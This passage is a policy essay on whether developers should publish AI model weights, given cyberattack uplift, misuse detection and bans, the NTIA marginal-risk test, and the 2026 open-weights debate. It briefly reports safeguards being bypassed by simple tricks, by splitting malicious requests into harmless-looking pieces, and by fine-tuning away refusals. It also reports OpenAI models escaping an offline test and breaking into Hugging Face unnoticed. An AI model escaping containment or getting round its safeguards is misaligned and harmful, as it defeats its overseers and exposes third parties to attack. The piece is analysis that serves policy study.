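Open models are cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one run at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's runs achieved less. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. These prices are for using a model on someone else's servers, where the host can see the requests. An attacker who wants privacy has to find their own hardware and can't count on the same price.

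### What the gap buys

The main reply to the objection is that even a few months give defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used this time to give trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. In Anthropic's tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model for hacking.

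This reply depends on keeping attackers away from the closed model during those months. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview by choosing who could use it. A developer that sells a model to the public has to rely on its safeguards, including bans. A ban that forces someone to use a model from several months ago is still useful if defenders have addressed the vulnerabilities that the older model can find.

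Finding a flaw is only part of the work, however. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users in an update. Defenders can therefore lose part of their head start by publishing a fix.

It is also unclear how much the head start achieved. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight in April, because little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October made him less confident. Defenders had also had months to use Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 appeared, so the lack of visible change could mean either that the danger was small or that their preparation had worked.

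Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that open models trail closed ones by about six months and expects the gap to last. The essay treats the gap as useful mainly because it gives people warning of AI systems that might try to take over. It sees less need to restrict open models in advance to prevent criminal hacking, because it expects governments to act after the first serious damage.

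### When one developer holds back

The objection can also support keeping weights private. If bans fail because good open-weight models exist, then publishing a better one would make bans fail more often. Open models lag behind API-only models because the companies with the strongest models have not published their weights, and any of those companies could remove most of that gap in a day by publishing them.

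But this gives other developers much less reason to withhold their weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out in mid-June 2026. Moonshot, another Chinese company, planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July. CAISI found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on the browser test, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2's weights, attackers would have had to wait about six weeks for a better open-weight model.

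Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks gives defenders little time to prepare, and once Z.ai published the weights, anyone hosting the model could run it without those controls.

How much a developer achieves by withholding its model's weights depends on how far the model is ahead of the best one that others will publish. That lead may be several months for a company at the front and perhaps a few weeks for one in the middle of the field.

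## The objection that AI adds little to attacks and that openness helps defenders

A long lead over open models matters little if even the best model barely helps attackers. When OpenAI announced the five bans in February 2024, it wrote that its models gave "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking. It had already tested GPT-4 with outside security experts, who found that the model added little to what people could do with public tools that use no AI. Microsoft likewise reported in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) that it had seen no "particularly novel or unique" techniques and no significant attacks that used the models it monitored.

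In the formula, this means that *C* was small, so closing the accounts averted little harm, and publishing GPT-4 would have given the five groups little they lacked. The example OpenAI gave the NTIA six weeks later therefore shows that a developer can ban state hackers, but not that the ban prevented much harm.

OpenAI answered that threats change and that it wanted to stay ahead of them. It expected the methods of the most skilled attackers to show what others would try later. This is a good reason to monitor a service but a weaker one to withhold a model like GPT-4, because monitoring mostly gives the developer information.

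### The marginal-risk test

The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the harm it adds beyond what people can already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, published in the same month as the bans, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to assess this risk. An assessor identifies a specific threat, then works out how much of that harm happens without open models and how well existing defenses cope. The assessor then examines the evidence that open models make things worse, considers how easy it is to defend against the extra harm, and sets out the assumptions behind the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

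They then applied the test to the automated search for software flaws and judged the marginal risk low. Attackers had long had free tools for this, and the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. They also doubted that a closed model's developer could reliably spot such misuse, since looking for flaws is routine security work.

They came to the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had already made vast numbers of these with open models, which users can train to depict a particular person and in some cases run on a phone. So even in early 2024, AI added little to some kinds of misuse and a lot to others. Some of the paper's authors worked for organizations that publish open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but this finding doesn't make their employers look good.

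The NTIA adopted the marginal-risk test in its report of 30 July 2024. Its *Background* chapter sets three conditions that a risk must meet to count as marginal. These conditions correspond to the three terms of the formula, because *d* × (*C* − *O*) is also the harm per misuser that a developer adds by publishing.

| The NTIA's condition | Term in the formula | When publishing adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
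| The risk is greater with published weights than with private ones | *d* | The developer would have caught nobody anyway |
| The risk is greater than from other technology, such as search engines | *C* | The model gives attackers no uplift |
| The risk goes beyond that of weights already published | *O* | An existing open model is just as useful to attackers |

The formula may understate the harm of publishing a model, because users can train away its refusals and make it more useful to attackers than the closed version was. The NTIA cited researchers who did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

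NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. The risk probably depended on the kind of attack and the attacker's skill, and some hackers might not find it worthwhile to rebuild their methods around AI. In its *Recommendations*, NTIA concluded that the evidence was too thin either to justify restricting weights or to show that restrictions would never be justified. It advised the government to monitor the risks without restricting the models then available (NTIA, 2024).

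Monitoring was to include what the agency called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Estimates from 2026 put this gap at four to seven months for hacking.

The NTIA was judging the models of mid-2024, and it acknowledged a weakness in its own method. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so they may find evidence that a new one is dangerous only after its release, when nobody can withdraw the weights. The agency also warned against using the test to justify releasing an unsafe model on the grounds that equally unsafe ones already exist.

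### What attackers have gained since 2024

In October 2025 OpenAI reached nearly the same conclusion as before. Nimmo and colleagues found no evidence that its models had given attackers new tactics or "novel offensive capabilities". One Russian-speaking malware developer was refused when he asked directly for malicious code, so he asked for harmless-looking pieces that he could assemble elsewhere. The users of a group of Chinese-language accounts wanted phishing emails in several languages and help with malware. They discussed in detail how to encrypt the malware's traffic, but then used a single fixed key. OpenAI thought they mainly wanted "incremental efficiency".

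OpenAI could not see what these people did outside ChatGPT, so it was judging the help they got rather than the damage they did. AI can also increase harm without giving attackers a new capability. Someone who sends ten times as many convincing emails as before probably has more victims. A month before OpenAI's report, Anthropic had caught GTG-1002 using Claude for most of the hands-on work of a spying campaign.

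The largest public set of cases since then comes from Guru and colleagues at Anthropic, who analyzed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE's catalog of attack methods and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

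Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, and 560 of them used it to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or getting from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Over the year, requests for phishing and for building attack tools became less common, while requests to find user accounts on a victim's system and to automate the removal of data became more common. Anthropic concluded that people were using AI for more dangerous work without necessarily being more skilled themselves.

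The rise from 33% to 56% is weaker evidence of growing uplift than it looks. Anthropic chose these accounts from a larger number of bans because it had enough detail about them, so they may not be typical. The company also devised the score itself, adding together points for how threatening the user is, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have. It added the points rather than multiplying them so that an account with a zero on one of these could still score highly, such as a beginner who meant no harm but accidentally built a working exploit. This makes sense for deciding which cases to investigate, but Anthropic acknowledges that the score does not predict whether an attack would succeed. The score also doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't compare what users did with what they could have done without Claude.

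Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may also explain part of the rise. If so, the company was missing more dangerous users earlier, and *d* was lower then than its ban count suggested.

Tests of the models themselves show a clearer change. AISI has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023, and it counted the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 among the largest jumps it had seen. The simulated networks it used at the time contained deliberate weaknesses. By December, AISI had a harder network called Zero Energy, with better security and no planted route for an attacker to find. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy on their own.

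Real attacks have also changed. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attacks by AI agents in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agents probed many internet-facing systems in turn, knocking some services offline and breaking into others. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the agency's finding that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capabilities. But attackers could now work faster and more persistently, at low cost, using "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

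Those attacks would also show no novel capability by OpenAI's standard of October 2025, yet they did serious damage. The objection that AI adds little to cyberattacks was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it no longer holds in general. It still applies to small jobs such as translating a document or fixing a script, which people can do with plenty of other tools.

Greater uplift makes detection more valuable only if open models don't catch up. If uplift grows tenfold and open models stay 60% as useful, as in the earlier example, a ban is worth ten times as much. But the attackers the NCSC described used open models, which raise *O*, or resold access, which lowers *d*. So the evidence that defeats this objection also supports two other objections.

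One can also accept that AI is now good at hacking and still expect limited harm. Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that an open-weight Mythos would have brought more security incidents, but as "an acceleration" of existing trends rather than a sudden change. He points to the attack on Firefox that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3. It could steal files from anyone who visited a certain website, but a criminal would still have had to set up the site and get people to visit it. The NCSC took a graver view in a December post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the NCSC's title is about what models can do, while Lambert was predicting how much damage would follow.

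This evidence doesn't show how much AI helps with biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. In 2024 the NTIA thought that existing models didn't help people make such weapons any more than the internet did, and that information might not be the main obstacle anyway, because someone still has to produce the pathogen in a laboratory. An AI agent, by contrast, can carry out an entire cyberattack on computers. AI could therefore help less with biological attacks than with cyberattacks, but a successful biological attack could be far harder to contain.

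### The case that openness helps defenders

Even if AI helps attackers a great deal, publishing weights could be worthwhile if it helps defenders more. More than 200 organizations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July that urged the US government not to prohibit open weights. The signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face and several security firms. Many signatories sell products or computing power to people who use open models. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

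A recent break-in made the letter urgent. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped from an internal test that was supposed to be offline, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not notice for several days. Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model, because a closed model had refused to help.

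The signatories drew on this kind of experience when they argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. A closed model's safeguards can block a defender who asks the same questions as an attacker, and a company under attack has no time to work around refusals. The company may also not want to send confidential files to another company. With an open model, it can avoid both problems.

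However, Hugging Face needed a model that would cooperate, and a fairly good one was already available, so its experience does not show that it needed the weights of OpenAI's strongest model. A developer could also help defenders by verifying them and relaxing its safeguards for them, as Anthropic does. But the developer then decides who counts as a defender, and a small hospital or a foreign company may not have been verified when an attack begins.

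The letter also relies on an old argument for open-source software, that if many people examine the code, someone will find the flaws. Researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work. But fixing a model is harder than fixing a program. A software update removes the flaw for everyone who installs it, but someone who wants to misuse an open model can keep the old version. Openness therefore probably does more to improve the next model than to make the published one safer. Findings about one model also help attackers against others. The NTIA noted that a trick for bypassing Llama 2's safeguards also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

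The signatories added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that they can be stolen. The Hugging Face break-in supports the first point well. Misuse detection did not help, because there was no malicious customer to ban and the developer overlooked what its own models were doing. But those models would have been no safer on thousands of other people's computers. Theft would be a more serious failure for the argument for API-only access, since the thieves could use the model unmonitored while most defenders had no copy. Even so, a theft would at first give the model to one group rather than to everyone, as publication does.

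Kapoor and colleagues' last argument was about concentration. If most of the economy depends on a few closed models, one company's outage or mistake can affect everyone. They compared this to Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in widely used processors that left a huge number of computers vulnerable at once. Open models reduce the dependence on a few providers. If everyone downloads the same model, they still share its weaknesses, although they can at least modify their copies. This is a strong reason to want good open models, but it has little to do with whether the most dangerous model should be open.

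### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, replied within days in a statement from the company. He agreed with much of the letter, including that open weights widen access to AI and give customers more control. But he disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

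His example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as with Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. Defense would still be slower than attack if every defender had the same model, because people would have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

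Even in cybersecurity, attackers and defenders with equal access to AI do not benefit equally. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September 2026, argues that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can. It quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. After finding a flaw, a defender may still have to persuade a manager to take an important system offline and fix it. A better model doesn't help much with that, but it does help an attacker build the working exploit they need.

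Supporters of the letter can answer that defenders have better access to their own systems, so they can search their code before releasing it and watch for intruders in ways outsiders can't. Guru and colleagues, who work for Amodei, expect AI to favor defenders in the long run, after a difficult transition. Lambert also thinks open models help balance attack and defense. On biology, supporters can point out that a model can't do the laboratory work for an amateur, and can ask governments to control dangerous materials instead of model weights.

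Those answers are fairly good for cybersecurity over several years, but weaker for the first months after a powerful model appears, when defenders have not yet fixed the flaws it can find. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools when they judged the cyber risk low. Defenders keep that advantage for a while if a developer first shares its strongest model with them privately, but lose it if the developer publishes the model straight away. Laboratory work is a real obstacle to biological attacks, but nobody can infer from software security how long it will remain one.

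The two sides differ most on when the evidence should come. The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wanted test results before release. Waiting for harm avoids restricting models because of fears that prove false, and tests can be wrong. But the developer can't undo the release if the harm does appear. Waiting could be reasonable for a model that might make ordinary hacking somewhat easier, but it makes little sense for one that might help start a pandemic.

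### Publishing a model and forbidding its publication

People often confuse whether a developer should publish a particular model's weights with whether a government should forbid it to. The misuse-detection argument is mainly about the developer's choice. A developer does not need proof of danger to withhold its weights, and it can publish them later if it was too cautious. A government ban, by contrast, overrides developers who disagree and has to be enforced.

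One option the NTIA considered in 2024 was to ban the publication of certain weights but let the public use the models through a hosted service, which would make API-only deployment compulsory for those models. The agency thought this would burden open-model developers heavily and should require significant evidence of risk. It would also depend on other countries' cooperation.

The same evidence can therefore justify withholding a model without justifying a ban. The thin evidence of 2024 was a good reason not to pass a law, but it did not mean OpenAI had to publish GPT-4. The stronger evidence of 2026 gives the developer of the best hacking model a good reason to keep it closed. It is a weaker reason for an American ban, which would not by itself have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 in China. The signatories of the July letter asked the government not to prohibit open weights, but they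 did not ask every developer to publish.

Amodei supports mandatory testing, which would leave most models unrestricted but could still lead a government to block a particular one. To block a model, the government would need what the NTIA called a threshold, a measured level of risk at which it would consider intervening. Neither Amodei's statement nor the letter proposes a threshold.
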